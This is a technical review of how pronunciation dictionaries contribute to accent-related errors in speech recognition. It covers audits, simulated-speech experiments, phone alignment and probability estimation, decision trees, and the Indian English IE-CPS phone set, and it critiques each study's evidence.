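*The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022) reports that DARLA's word error rate on speech from the Appalachian region was 59.5% for Southern English and 47.2% for Midland English. Neither of the rhythm measures it tested, the share of speaking time taken up by vowels and the variation in vowel length, reliably predicted the errors. Because its error rate was nearly 50% even for the Midland speakers, DARLA is a poor proxy for a modern commercial recogniser.

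A new dictionary could correct only some of the errors from the shift. If a speaker's vowel in "fist" has moved all the way to the model's IY, listing the word as F IY S T would help. If the vowel has stopped halfway, the acoustic model has to learn the new sound, which is where Lai and colleagues recommend making the change.

### Sounds and errors in the Pacific Northwest

*A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, by Michael Scott and three colleagues, tried to link errors to particular sounds without access to the recognisers' internal components. It found average gaps of 5 to 8 points, but it tested only 16 people, four per group, on the 2022 versions of four companies' systems.

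All the speakers read the listed words in the phrase "write ___ today". This shared phrase removes differences in wording, as the identical phrases did in Koenecke and colleagues' audit. It also makes some errors more likely than in ordinary speech, because "write pen today" and "write pin today" are equally odd, so the language model does little to distinguish them.

The researchers devised a phonetic error rate to compare sounds instead of words. Linguists had already transcribed the phones each person actually said. The researchers looked up the recogniser's output in a regional version of CMUdict and counted the differences between the two sets of phones:

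Phonetic error rate = (substituted + deleted + inserted phones) / phones actually spoken

Suppose someone says "pen" as P IH N. If the recogniser writes "pin", the word is wrong but all three phones match, so the phonetic error rate is zero. If it writes "pan", one phone in three is wrong. A wrong word with matching phones suggests a dictionary problem, because the recogniser seems to have identified the sounds correctly and matched them to the wrong word. The paper counts a substitution in its own example of "pen" transcribed as "pin", which does not follow from its definition.

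The phonetic error rate was 42% to 54% lower than the WER, depending on the system. Scott and colleagues take this to confirm that the acoustic model is the main source of bias. This is weak evidence, because a wrong word usually shares some phones with the right one whatever caused the error. Scoring with the regional dictionary instead of CMUdict lowered the phonetic error rate by another 2% to 3%, but nobody put the regional dictionary into a recogniser.

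The paper also counts how many errors occurred where a speaker used certain accent features. Added up over the four systems, the counts are:

| Group | "Caught" kept distinct from "cot" | "Pin" and "pen" merged | Final consonants dropped, as in "tes" for "test" | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6,305 |
| White | 9 | 5 | 12 | 4,951 |
| Chicanx | 22 | 0 | 10 | 10,050 |
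| Yakama | 0 | 8 | 31 | 9,530 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that the two vowel features drive the extra errors, especially for African American speakers. But the three features together coincide with only 133 of 30,836 errors (0.4%), and counts this small cannot explain a gap of 5 to 8 points. The true share may be higher, because the linguists marked only a few instances of each feature per speaker.

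The features also call for different remedies. If someone says "pen" as P IH N, the dictionary needs a new entry. Someone who keeps "caught" distinct from "cot" may already match a dictionary that gives the words different vowels. If the recogniser still writes "cot" for "caught", the more likely cause is the one the paper suggests, an acoustic model trained mostly on people who pronounce the two words alike.

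### What the simulated conversations showed

The most striking evidence that the dictionary causes errors comes from a 1998 experiment by Don McAllaster, Larry Gillick and two colleagues. They left the dictionary unchanged and made artificial speech to match its pronunciations. Jurafsky and colleagues summarise the result as a fall in WER from 40% to 8% when the dictionary pronunciation matched the actual one, which makes it sound as though the researchers had corrected the dictionary.

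McAllaster and Gillick (1999) explain the method in *Studies in Acoustic Training and Language Modeling Using Simulated Speech Data*. They started with the words of real Switchboard conversations and converted each word to phones, then to triphones. For each part of a triphone, they drew a random length from the acoustic model, then random sound measurements to fill it. The recogniser could process the resulting series of numbers like a recording.

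They did this once using only pronunciations from the recogniser's dictionary, and once using the phones that trained listeners had heard in the real conversations. To avoid testing an acoustic model on its own output, they also ran the recogniser with a second model trained on different recordings.

| Test material | WER, model that made the speech | WER, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversation | 48.2% | 48.8% |
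| Simulated from actual pronunciations | 41.3% | 43.9% |
| Simulated from dictionary pronunciations | 4.3% | 10.8% |

The two simulated versions differ only in their pronunciations, so pronunciation must account for the gap of 33 to 37 points between them. McAllaster and Gillick concluded that most of the recogniser's errors on real conversation came from varied pronunciation that it failed to model.

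That conclusion goes too far, because the simulation removes almost every other difficulty. The sounds come from acoustic models much like the recogniser's own, so a simulated T is always a fairly typical T. In *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, Wegmann and Gillick (2010) later measured this effect on newspaper sentences read aloud. The WER was 18% on the real recordings and 0.2% on simulated ones.

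They then made new test material by cutting real recordings into 10-millisecond frames and replacing each frame with a random one that the aligner had assigned to the same part of the same triphone. The WER fell from 17.7% to 0.6%. In real speech, a slightly unusual vowel stays unusual for its whole length, but the recogniser treats each frame as independent evidence, so its confidence becomes far too high. Shuffling breaks up these runs of unusual frames. It also scatters any non-standard pronunciations among standard ones, so the test does not fully separate the effect of the runs from the effect of pronunciation. An error in real speech can easily have both causes, and correcting the dictionary would then remove only one of them.

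The simulation may also exaggerate the harm from non-standard pronunciations. The listeners had to label every sound, even one halfway between the dictionary's vowel and another vowel. When they chose the other vowel, the simulation produced a typical example of it, which is further from the dictionary pronunciation than what the speaker said.

Even if the 33 to 37 points were right for real speech, no ordinary dictionary could recover them. In 72 minutes of Switchboard, people said "that" 328 times and pronounced it 117 different ways, of which the dictionary listed two. Adding the other pronunciations would leave many words sharing a pronunciation. Livescu gives the example of "don't", which speakers sometimes pronounced like "doe", "own", "oh" or "done". In the simulation, the dictionary already listed the pronunciation used for every word. For real speech, it would have to predict which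 pronunciation each speaker will use next.

The figures are therefore an upper limit on what better pronunciations could achieve. Livescu notes that real attempts to model pronunciation have often reduced errors, but by much less than such analyses suggest. The experiment also used casual American speech, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the gap in error rates between accents comes from the dictionary.

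### Sorting a handful of errors

A developer deciding whether to rewrite a pronunciation dictionary can start by analysing a small sample of errors by hand. Serditova, Tang and Steffens (2025) began their study, *Automatic Speech Recognition Biases in Newcastle English*, this way, separating errors of pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar.

The invented example below shows how the checks work together. A hybrid recogniser using CMUdict has made seven errors with speakers from several places. The alignment scores are averages per frame. Higher scores (closer to zero) are better, and a good match scores about −50.

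| Said | Output | Result of the check | Would a new pronunciation fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| thin slices | tin slices | TH scores −58, T scores −50 | Yes |
| the last letter | the lost letter | AE scores −60, AA scores −51 | Yes |
| write pen today | write pin today | EH scores −59, IH scores −50 | Not in this sentence |
| she made a fist | she made a feast | IH scores −63, IY scores −62 | No |
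| outwith office hours | out with office hours | "Outwith" is not in the dictionary | No |
| the car needs washed | the car needs washing | Standard phones score −51; a local language model corrects it | No |
| turn left at the bank | turn left the bank | Correct on a clean recording | No |

"Thin" and "last" are the clearest cases of errors caused by pronunciation. In both, the speaker's phone fits the audio well, the phone listed in the dictionary does not, and the language model gives the right word a higher probability. The speaker who said "last" is a Londoner who uses the long vowel of "palm".

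"Pen" has an equally clear mismatch, but adding the pronunciation P IH N makes it sound identical to "pin", and the context in "write ___ today" doesn't help the language model choose between them. The same new entry would work in "lend me a pen to sign this" because the context favors "pen".

Neither vowel fits "fist". Switching the entry to IY would gain only one point per frame, too little to justify a change that might be wrong for the next speaker. Fixing this error requires a better acoustic model.

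"Outwith" needs a dictionary entry as a new word rather than a new pronunciation. "Needs washed" is ordinary grammar in Scotland, but the recogniser got it wrong because the language model gave "needs washing" a higher probability. The recogniser missed "at" because of background noise.

The reference group has dictionary errors too, so two clear fixes out of seven do not mean that a new dictionary would close two-sevenths of the gap. Suppose the accent group has 20 errors per 100 words, of which a dictionary could fix 6, and the reference group has 10, of which it could fix 1. Correcting all of these errors in both groups, without causing new ones, would leave 14 errors against 9 and reduce the gap from 10 points to 5.

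## Working out which sounds speakers substitute

Sorting errors by hand can show that "thin" needs a pronunciation with T, but CMUdict has too many entries to check one at a time. Developers instead look for substitution rules, which describe how speakers of an accent replace a phone in the standard dictionary with another, possibly only in some contexts. The rule "TH becomes T" covers "thin", "bath" and every other word with the TH phone, including words that nobody in the recordings said.

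Developers can take these rules from published descriptions of the accent, pay linguists to transcribe recordings, or have a program transcribe them.

### Books, linguists and phone recognisers

The cheapest method is to read phoneticians' descriptions of the major English accents, which let a developer compile a list of rules without recording anyone. But these descriptions seldom say how often speakers make each substitution, and some are decades old. Descriptions of Indian English often mention that V and W sound alike, for example, but *Study of Indian English Pronunciation Variabilities relative to Received Pronunciation* (Pal, Jain and colleagues, 2022) leaves this out of its list because newer research had found it to be a weaker feature than people thought. Books also tend to describe a typical speaker, whereas someone from Leeds may have the northern vowel in "bath" but not in "cup".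 *Pronunciation Variation Modelling using Accent Features* (Tjalve and Huckvale, 2005) proposes working with separate accent features instead of whole dialects, to describe each person's speech in more detail.

Linguists who transcribe recordings can find out what speakers actually said and how often, but the work is very slow. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) cites an estimate of 120 person-years to transcribe and align 1,200 hours of British speech, or about five weeks of work for each hour of recording. Linguists also disagree, especially about sounds that fall between two symbols. Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRiSM* that a phonetic transcription has no single correct answer, because it depends on the guidelines, the transcriber's judgement and the choice of symbols.

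A phone recogniser transcribes speech as phones instead of words. It can process thousands of hours of speech cheaply, but most phone recognisers learned from labels that other software had generated from written text. Those labels give "thin" a TH however the speaker pronounces it, so the recogniser learns to predict TH there. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that these programs often "correct" speech towards standard pronunciations.

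The Speech Accent Archive contains recordings of people from around the world reading the same English paragraph. *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition* (Bharadwaj, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared recognisers on it using an error rate based on features such as voicing and lip rounding, so that a near miss counts for less than a completely wrong sound. The best score was 7.8%. In the *PRiSM* tests, a program that converted the text into standard pronunciations, without hearing any of the recordings, scored 10.2%. The best recogniser's error rate was therefore only about a quarter lower than that of a program that could not detect an accent at all. Some of the remaining errors are probably differences in notation, but a developer looking for departures from the dictionary can't rely on a tool that misses many of them.

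Better training labels make recognisers more accurate. In *Scaling Human and G2P Supervision for Robust Phonetic Transcription*, Metzger, Srivastava and Mukhamedvaleev (2026) trained recognisers on about 40 hours of speech with either human labels or labels generated from text. The human labels reduced the average error rate from 5.5% to 3.4%. Adding thousands of hours of generated labels helped only when the recogniser had less than 20 to 30 hours of human ones. But on Italian and German speakers, whose accents were new to it, the best recogniser had an error rate of 3.6%, compared with 3.5% for a program that used only the text. The people who labelled those recordings used broad categories, which may have hidden many of the differences that the recogniser detected.

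Published error rates for phone recognisers need checking for the same problem. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) and *Limitations of MLLR Adaptation with Spanish-Accented English* (Clarke and Jurafsky) both used standard pronunciations as the correct answers. If a speaker said "thin" with a T and the recogniser correctly transcribed the T, that would have counted as an error. In Clarke and Jurafsky's test of Spanish speakers, the error rate was 67% for English sounds that Spanish lacks and 58% for the rest, but some of those errors may have been substitutions that the recogniser transcribed correctly.

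Software is more dependable when it only has to check a suspected rule. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) does this for consonants dropped at the ends of words. The researchers added a second pronunciation of words such as "accent", without the final T, and used forced alignment to choose the version that fitted each recording better. This method cannot discover a substitution that nobody has listed, but in earlier work they cite, it came close to the performance of human analysts, who agreed with one another about 88% of the time.

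### Aligning the standard and observed phones

Rules from a book can be used directly, but a transcription first has to be compared with the dictionary, and the two sequences of phones often differ in length. For example, a Hindi speaker might say "film" as F IY L AH M, roughly "feelum", while CMUdict lists F IH L M. The sequences are usually aligned by edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, as is done when calculating word error rate.

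Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i phones in the dictionary entry and the first j phones the speaker used. It is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i − 1, j) + 1, if the speaker deleted a phone
- D(i, j − 1) + 1, if the speaker inserted one
- D(i − 1, j − 1), plus 1 if the two current phones differ

The program fills in a grid from the top left, with the dictionary's phones down the side and the speaker's along the top.

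| | Start | F | IY | L | AH | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| F | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| IH | 2 | 1 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| L | 3 | 2 | 2 | **1** | **2** | 3 |
| M | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The bottom right cell gives the distance, 2. The program then works backwards through the cells that produced this number, shown in bold, to recover the alignment:

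| Dictionary | F | IH | L | – | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | F | IY | L | AH | M |

The speaker substituted IY for IH and inserted AH.

Sometimes several alignments have the same distance. CMUdict lists "bird" as B ER D, with one phone for the vowel and the R together. If a speaker says B AH R D, the program can treat AH as a substitute for ER and R as an insertion, or R as the substitute and AH as the insertion. Both alignments have a distance of 2. The speaker replaced one phone with two, but neither alignment shows this. Pal and colleagues avoided this by using an aligner that can match one phone to a pair.

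### Turning counts into probabilities

After aligning many words, the program counts what happened to each standard phone. The probability that speakers replace phone s with phone o is

P(o | s) = number of times o replaced s / number of times s occurred

Kitashov, Svitanko and Dutta (2018), in *Foreign English Accent Adjustment by Learning Phonetic Patterns*, did this with transcriptions from the Speech Accent Archive. They give counts for the vowel of "red", which occurred 82 times in the American version:

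| What the speaker said | Count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same vowel | 61 | 74% |
| The vowel of "see" | 9 | 11% |
| A vowel like the start of "day" | 5 | 6% |
| The first vowel of "about" | 3 | 4% |
| Four other replacements, once each | 4 | 5% |

With so few examples, the 95% interval for the 11% figure runs from about 6% to 20%. The four replacements that each occurred once may be slips of the tongue or transcription errors. Developers therefore set thresholds for accepting a rule. Pal and colleagues required at least 150 occurrences and a confidence score of at least 0.10 from their aligner.

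### Indic TIMIT

Yarra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Indic TIMIT and Indic English lexicon*, applied this kind of comparison to Indian English. They recorded 80 people, 16 from each of five groups of Indian languages, with equal numbers of men and women. Everyone read the same 2,342 sentences from TIMIT, a standard collection of American speech. The resulting recordings, about 240 hours, would take 24 person-years to transcribe at the rate estimated for British speech. Two linguists transcribed one recording of each sentence, about three hours of speech.

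Yarra and colleagues then aligned these transcriptions with TIMIT's. TIMIT has several American readers for many of the sentences, so the researchers used whichever reader was closest to the Indian speaker.

| | Share of all aligned positions | Per 100 American phones |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 51.77% | 60.6 |
| Substituted | 32.88% | 38.5 |
| Deleted | 0.71% | 0.8 |
| Inserted | 14.64% | 17.2 |

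The published percentages include insertions in their 100% total. When insertions are excluded, the Indian speakers matched about 61% of the American phones. Yarra and colleagues conclude that Indian pronunciation is "largely different" from that of native speakers.

These counts depend heavily on the choice of symbols. The linguists used the International Phonetic Alphabet, which has symbols for far more sounds than English needs, and the researchers converted their transcriptions to the 40 phones they took from CMUdict. The conversion hides some differences. For example, many Indian speakers pronounce T and D as retroflex sounds, with the tip of the tongue curled back. CMUdict has no label for these, so a retroflex T has to count as an ordinary T. Kitashov and colleagues measured this loss by comparing their automatic rules with 20 that phonologists had found by hand. Their program recovered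 all 20 with the full set of 169 symbols, but 13 with 39 CMUdict phones, and retroflex sounds were among those it missed.

The conversion can also create differences. If a linguist writes the vowel and R of "bird" as two symbols, the alignment shows a substitution and an insertion, although the speaker may sound quite similar to an American. This may help explain why insertions outnumber deletions by 20 to 1. Another likely reason is that TIMIT's transcriptions record what the American readers actually said, so when an American runs two sounds together and an Indian speaker pronounces both, the second counts as an insertion.

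There is also no comparison between pairs of American readers, who would not match perfectly either, so we can't tell how much of the 39% substitution rate is due to accent.

The speakers were students and a few staff at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, with an average age of 25. Their first languages cover about 90% of India's population, but people with less education in English may make more or different substitutions. The dictionary released with the recordings, the Indic English lexicon, uses rules from a published description of Indian English instead of these counts.

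### Checking the textbook rules

Pal and colleagues tested the published rules on a larger share of the same recordings. One of the two linguists transcribed another 13,632 of them, bringing the total to 15,974, or about 20 hours of speech. The researchers kept all 108 phonetic symbols the linguists had used and compared the transcriptions with BEEP, a British pronunciation dictionary.

Pal and colleagues confirmed eight rules. The table below shows how often speakers made each change where it could apply. The final column, added for this report, translates the rules into CMUdict's phones.

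| British sound | Indian English sound | Frequency | Change to CMUdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sound of "thin" | T with the tongue against the teeth | 83% | TH to T |
| First sound of "then" | D with the tongue against the teeth | 67% | DH to D |
| Z (Hindi, Telugu and Bengali speakers) | S | 55–59% | Z to S |
| Vowel of "bit" (mainly speakers of northern and eastern languages) | Vowel of "beat" | 82% | IH to IY |
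| Vowel of "dress" | A vowel like the start of "day" | 91% | EH to EY, a rough match |
| T and D | Retroflex T and D | 85% and 82% | None: no label |
| Vowel of "cup" | First vowel of "about" | 93% | None: both are AH |
| L | A short vowel, then L | 18% | Often none: "natural" already ends in AH L |

Only the first four rules clearly change the dictionary. The most frequent rule, for the vowel of "cup", changes nothing because CMUdict already uses the same label for both sounds.

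The conversion also removes a distinction that many Indian speakers make. They begin "thin" with the tongue against the teeth and "tin" with the tongue curled back, but both words become T IH N in CMUdict's phones.

Pal and colleagues also found eight patterns missing from the descriptions they had consulted. Speakers used the vowel of "boot" in words like "foot" in 75% of cases, although a separate study had already reported that some Indian speakers merge the two. They pronounced an R after the vowel of words like "nurse" in 53% of cases, where the British dictionary, BEEP, has none. They put a vowel before the N in endings such as "-tion" in 89% of cases. The last two patterns are new only by comparison with BEEP. CMUdict already has both, so an American dictionary needs no change for either.

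Several well-known rules failed to appear:

- Bengali, Oriya and Assamese speakers kept V in 94% of cases, instead of using a sound like "bh".
- Gujarati and Marathi speakers kept F in 98% of cases, instead of using a sound like "ph".
- Hindi, Telugu and Bengali speakers mostly did not turn the "sh" sound into S.
- Speakers rarely put a vowel before "school" or "speech", added a Y before "every", or lengthened the double consonants in words like "matter".
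- Speakers did replace the gliding vowels of "day" and "go" with steady ones, but these were short, while the books describe them as long.

These rules may still hold for other speakers. For instance, descriptions link "iskool" to Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, and speakers at an elite institute may avoid a pronunciation that teachers correct. *An Investigation of Indian Native Language Phonemic Influences on L2 English Pronunciations* (2022) then examined the new rules by speakers' first language, which matters when adapting a dictionary to a particular region.

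One linguist produced at least 85% of the transcriptions, so that person's habits could affect every rule. If they seldom marked vowel length, for example, long vowels would look short throughout. To check consistency, Pal and colleagues had the linguist transcribe some recordings twice and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

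The result was 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that the linguist was consistent, but someone who always mishears a sound in the same way would also score well.

Finally, Pal and colleagues used the rules to rewrite the British dictionary and trained a program on it to predict pronunciations from spelling. They applied each rule to a random selection of the places where it fitted, in proportion to its frequency. On words left out of the training, the program's phone error rate was 25%, compared with 47% for the original British dictionary and 7% for one made directly from the transcriptions. The rules removed about half of the mismatch. The test is somewhat generous because the rules came from the same set of transcriptions as the test words. It also measures agreement with the linguists, which may not lead to fewer errors in a recogniser.

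### Learning when a rule applies

A single probability for each phone treats all contexts alike. That would not work for the "bath" words, because shortening the long southern vowel everywhere would also put the wrong vowel in "palm" and "father".

In *Using accent-specific pronunciation modelling for robust speech recognition*, Humphries, Woodland and Pearce (1996) worked out which sounds speakers substitute by using a decision tree, which sorts examples through a series of yes-or-no questions. They wanted a recogniser trained on speakers from London and south-east England to work for speakers from Lancashire and Yorkshire. They compared phonetic transcriptions of the northern speech with the standard pronunciations, and recorded each difference along with the sounds around it. The tree grouped contexts in which speakers made similar changes. They then used the tree to generate a new dictionary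 with northern pronunciations.

To see how a tree chooses its questions, suppose that southern AA occurs 200 times in the transcribed words, and northern speakers change it to AE in 100 of them. A common way to measure the uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of cases with each outcome. With an even split between AA and AE, the entropy is 1 bit. A good question divides the examples into groups with less uncertainty. These numbers are invented:

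| Question | Changed to AE if yes | Changed to AE if no | Average entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the previous phone voiced? | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.00 |
| Is the next phone F, TH or S? | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.47 |

The tree uses the second question, which separates "staff", "bath" and "grass" from "palm" and "father". The algorithm then searches for another question within each group. Asking whether the next phone is N might pick out "dance" and "plant" among the remaining words. Splitting stops when the groups are too small or further questions don't help, and each final group has its own probabilities.

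The tree can then supply a northern pronunciation for "giraffe" even if no northern speaker said the word, because the vowel comes before F. It also combines the evidence from "bath", "grass" and similar words, so it needs fewer examples of each. Humphries and colleagues found worthwhile improvements with only a small amount of northern speech. But neighbouring sounds do not always predict the vowel. Many northerners use the long vowel in "half" and the short one in "staff", although F follows in both. A question about spelling could separate the two words more reliably.

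Adding the northern pronunciations reduced the error rate by almost 20%. This is most likely a relative reduction, which would take a WER of 30% to slightly more than 24%. It is one of the more encouraging results for adapted dictionaries, but the conditions were favourable. The acoustic model was trained only on southern speakers, which left plenty of room for improvement, and it belonged to the generation of recognisers before neural networks. The figure also covers only northern speakers' errors, so it doesn't show how much of the gap with southern speakers remained.

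The result contrasts with that of Kamper and colleagues, whose South African dictionary made an American acoustic model perform worse. The difference may be partly due to how the pronunciations were chosen. Humphries and Woodland (1998), in *The use of accent-specific pronunciation dictionaries in acoustic model training*, went on to derive accent dictionaries directly from recordings, because writing them by hand is slow and expensive. If the recogniser's own acoustic model labels the recordings, each sound is labelled with the phone that matches it best in that model. A linguist might choose a different label, but the model's label is more useful to a recogniser that has to match similar sounds later.

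A decision tree can also learn from two existing dictionaries, without recordings. Loots and Niesler (2009) compared American, British and South African pronunciations of the same words and used decision trees to convert one accent into another, to see whether the American or British dictionaries could supply words missing from the South African one. This method avoids transcription, but someone must already have written a fairly large dictionary for the accent, and the tree will copy any mistakes in it.

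## Replacing the standard pronunciations

The quickest way to rewrite a whole dictionary is with a table that gives a replacement for each standard phone. A program swaps each phone in every entry for its replacement, so once the table exists nobody has to record or transcribe anything. *IE-CPS Lexicon* (Jain, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2021) used this method to convert CMUdict to Indian English.

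Adapting the dictionary to Indian English meant changing the phone set as well as the entries, because CMUdict has too few phone labels. With its phones, the Indian pronunciations of "thin" and "tin" are both written T IH N. The Indian English Common Phone Set (IE-CPS) has separate labels for their first sounds, so the words stay distinct.

### Labels borrowed from Indian languages

Most of the new labels come from the Common Phone Set. *A Common Attribute based Unified HTS framework for Speech Synthesis* (Ramani, Christina and colleagues, 2013) introduced the set for text-to-speech software in Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. All six languages share 25 phones, so using one label for each shared sound saved a lot of repeated work. The set has since grown into Indic TTS's *Common Label Set*, which covers 22 Indian languages.

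The labels use only Roman letters, with suffixes for extra detail. An x marks a retroflex sound, so t is a T made against the teeth and tx is one made with the tongue curled back. An h marks a puff of breath, as in kh, and a q marks sounds written in Indian scripts by adding a dot to a letter. Some labels look like CMUdict's but mean something else. TH in CMUdict is the first sound of "thin", while th in the Common Phone Set is a T made against the teeth with a puff of breath.

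A shared phone set is particularly useful for people who mix languages, such as someone who asks for their "current account balance" in an otherwise Hindi sentence. Sreeram, Dhawan and Sinha built a recogniser for this kind of speech in *Hindi-English Code-Switching Speech Corpus* (2018). Its dictionary has 3,649 Hindi words and 4,980 English words, all transcribed with one phone set. They wrote the pronunciations by hand, which would take far too long for all of CMUdict. The same group later proposed a table for converting CMUdict's phones, and Jain and colleagues adapted some of its choices.

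### Converting words with the table

Jain and colleagues chose the Indian phone that sounded closest to each English one, and included only changes that they considered common to most regions of India. These are the main ones:

| CMUdict | IE-CPS | What the new label stands for |
|---|---|---|
| T, D | tx, dx | Retroflex T and D |
| TH, DH | th, d | T (with a puff of breath) and D, both made against the teeth |
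| EY, OW | ee, oo | Long, steady vowels in "wait" and "boat" |
| V, W | w | One sound for both, between an English V and W |
| AA, AO | ou | One vowel for both "odd" and "ought" |
| Z | z or j | "Zip" can also begin like "jip" |
| ZH | jhq, z or j | Three options for the middle of "seizure" |

The consonant changes follow from the sounds of Indian languages, which lack the English T and D, made against the ridge behind the teeth, and the first sounds of "thin" and "then". They also don't distinguish V from W. Speakers of many of these languages use Z and the J of "joke" interchangeably, so Z has two replacements. ZH has a third replacement because contact with American and British English is gradually making it a separate sound in India.

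The program replaces each symbol in a CMUdict entry with a new label. "Thought" changes from TH AO T to th ou tx, where ou stands for the same vowel sound as AO. "Waited" changes from W EY T IH D to w ee tx i dx, where w is the label for both W and V.

Other words lose a distinction:

| Word | CMUdict | IE-CPS |
|---|---|---|
| vine | V AY N | w ai n |
| wine | W AY N | w ai n |
| rays | R EY Z | r ee z, or r ee j |
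| rage | R EY JH | r ee j |

"Vine" and "wine" now have the same pronunciation, so the recogniser has to rely on the language model to choose between them. "Rays" and "rage" sound the same only when the speaker uses the J sound in "rays".

### Renamings, mergers and splits

The table changes phones in three different ways. In a renaming, a phone gets one new label that no other phone uses. In a merger, two or more phones get the same label. In a split, one phone gets several labels. The whole of IE-CPS sorts as follows:

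| Type of change | Phones |
|---|---|
| Renamed consonants (19) | B→b, CH→c, D→dx, DH→d, F→f, G→g, HH→h, K→k, L→l, M→m, N→n, NG→ng, P→p, R→r, S→s, SH→sh, T→tx, TH→th, Y→y |
| Renamed vowels (13) | AE→ae, AH→a, AW→au, AY→ai, EH→e, ER→er, EY→ee, IH→i, IY→ii, OW→oo, OY→oy, UH→u, UW→uu |
| Mergers (4 phones) | AA and AO→ou; V and W→w |
| Splits (2 phones) | Z→z or j; ZH→jhq, z or j |
| Overlaps with the splits (1 phone) | JH→j |

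Renaming a phone has no effect by itself if developers train the acoustic model from scratch with the new dictionary. Every sound that was labelled T is now labelled tx, so the model learns the same sound under another name. This applies to 32 of the 39 phones, including the retroflex T and D, the dental sounds in "thin" and "then", and the long vowels in "wait" and "boat". The new labels may describe Indian English more accurately, but a recogniser trained only on Indian English would learn these sounds just as well with CMUdict's labels.

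Jain and colleagues overlook this when they explain one of their examples. Their recogniser transcribed "its disappointing" as "this appointing" with CMUdict, but got the phrase right with IE-CPS. They attribute the correction to the clear distinction between d in "this" and dx in "disappointing". But CMUdict already distinguishes the two sounds, as DH and D, and none of the phones in either phrase merges or splits. The correction must have some other cause, such as chance or a change elsewhere in the model. Overall, WER on Indian speech fell by up to 4 points, and any part of that reduction that came from the dictionary must likewise have come from the two mergers and the two splits.

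Renamings can matter when the recogniser also learns from other languages. If its training includes Hindi, it learns tx from both the T in "tea" and the retroflex T in Hindi words. Whether this helps depends on how similar the sounds are. Baby, Jawale and colleagues (2021), in *Non-native English lexicon creation for bilingual speech synthesis*, tested a similar idea in software that reads English and Hindi aloud, trained on one man's voice. They combined similar English and Hindi phones, reducing the total from 98 to 73. Ten Hindi speakers compared English words from the two versions. They preferred the combined phones for 9.8% of words and the separate ones for 28.9%, and rated the rest equally good or equally bad. A recogniser doesn't have to sound natural, so it may tolerate a rough match better, but the result is still a reason to test shared labels before adopting them.

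A new phone set also rules out the easiest use of an adapted dictionary, which is to swap it into an existing system without retraining the acoustic model. Jain and colleagues point out that developers can substitute IE-CPS directly, but a model trained with CMUdict's labels hasn't learned the phone tx and can't score it.

### What the mergers gain and lose

Merging V and W is easy to justify when speakers use one sound for both letters. Training separate models splits the recordings of that sound between them, so the recogniser chooses between "vine" and "wine" partly on accidental differences between the two models. With a single label, all the recordings train one model, and the language model selects the word that fits the context. The disadvantage is that the recogniser can no longer use the difference between V and W for speakers who do distinguish them.

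There is also some evidence that one table can serve speakers of many Indian languages. *Probing for Phonology in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025) describes this V–W sound, the retroflex T and a tapped R as uniform in the English of speakers of Hindi and other languages of the subcontinent.

Merging AA and AO is much riskier. It works for "odd" and "ought", but CMUdict also uses AA in "father", "calm" and "car". "Car" is K AA R and "core" is K AO R, so both become k ou r in IE-CPS. "Card" also matches "cord", "farm" matches "form" and, worst of all, "are" matches "or". Few Indian speakers pronounce these pairs alike. The language model will usually choose correctly between "are" and "or", but the recogniser can no longer use the difference in sound to distinguish these two very common words.

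The American phone AA corresponds to two Indian vowels, so a table that maps phones to phones cannot distinguish them. Baby and colleagues examined about 2,000 common words and found that spelling can. Hindi speakers use the vowel of "stalk" where the letter O represents AA, as in "admonish", and a long "ah" in words like "balm". A rule based on the letter O changed 6.4% of the words in CMUdict and left "car" and "father" unchanged.

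Another problem is that the splits can multiply a word's pronunciations. If the program lists every combination, a word with k Zs and m ZHs gets 2^k × 3^m pronunciations, so "diseases", with three Zs, would have eight. The choice of j as the alternative is also debatable. Pal and colleagues found that Hindi, Telugu and Bengali speakers often replace Z with S, but IE-CPS has no S option. Neither of its pronunciations of "rays" fits a speaker who says the word like "race".

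### Leaving out insertions and context

IE-CPS has no rules for adding or dropping sounds, and none that depend on neighbouring sounds or spelling. Jain and colleagues' main reasons are that substitutions are the most common kind of difference and that insertions vary by region. Hindi speakers often add vowels, for example, so a rule for this would make the dictionary less suitable for speakers from other regions.

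The practical saving is large. Rules based on spelling require a program that works out which letters correspond to which phones, and English makes this awkward. Yarra and colleagues give the example of "abnormal", which has eight letters but only six phones in one of its pronunciations. Their Indic English lexicon depends on this kind of program, as well as on a list of rules for particular contexts:

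- Speakers pronounce R before a consonant or at the end of a word.
- They pronounce a G after the NG sound in words spelled with "ng".
- They add a vowel before or inside a group of consonants at the start of a word.
- They voice P, T or K between vowels, so that it sounds closer to B, D or G.

The program then generates a new pronunciation for every combination of the rules that apply. If n rules apply to a word, this gives up to 2^n − 1 new pronunciations, so three rules give up to seven. The original dictionary, which combined British and American sources, grew from 362,751 entries to 542,917. IE-CPS avoids most of this growth, and anyone can apply it with a simple search-and-replace program.

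The drawback is that every new pronunciation has the same number of phones as the old one. If a speaker says "film" as "feelum", IE-CPS still lists four phones, f i l m, and the recogniser has to fit five sounds to them. Jain and colleagues say insertions happen only "a little more often" than deletions, but Yarra and colleagues counted nearly half as many insertions as substitutions. Some of those insertions may have come from how the linguists' symbols were converted, so it is hard to estimate how much this drawback matters.

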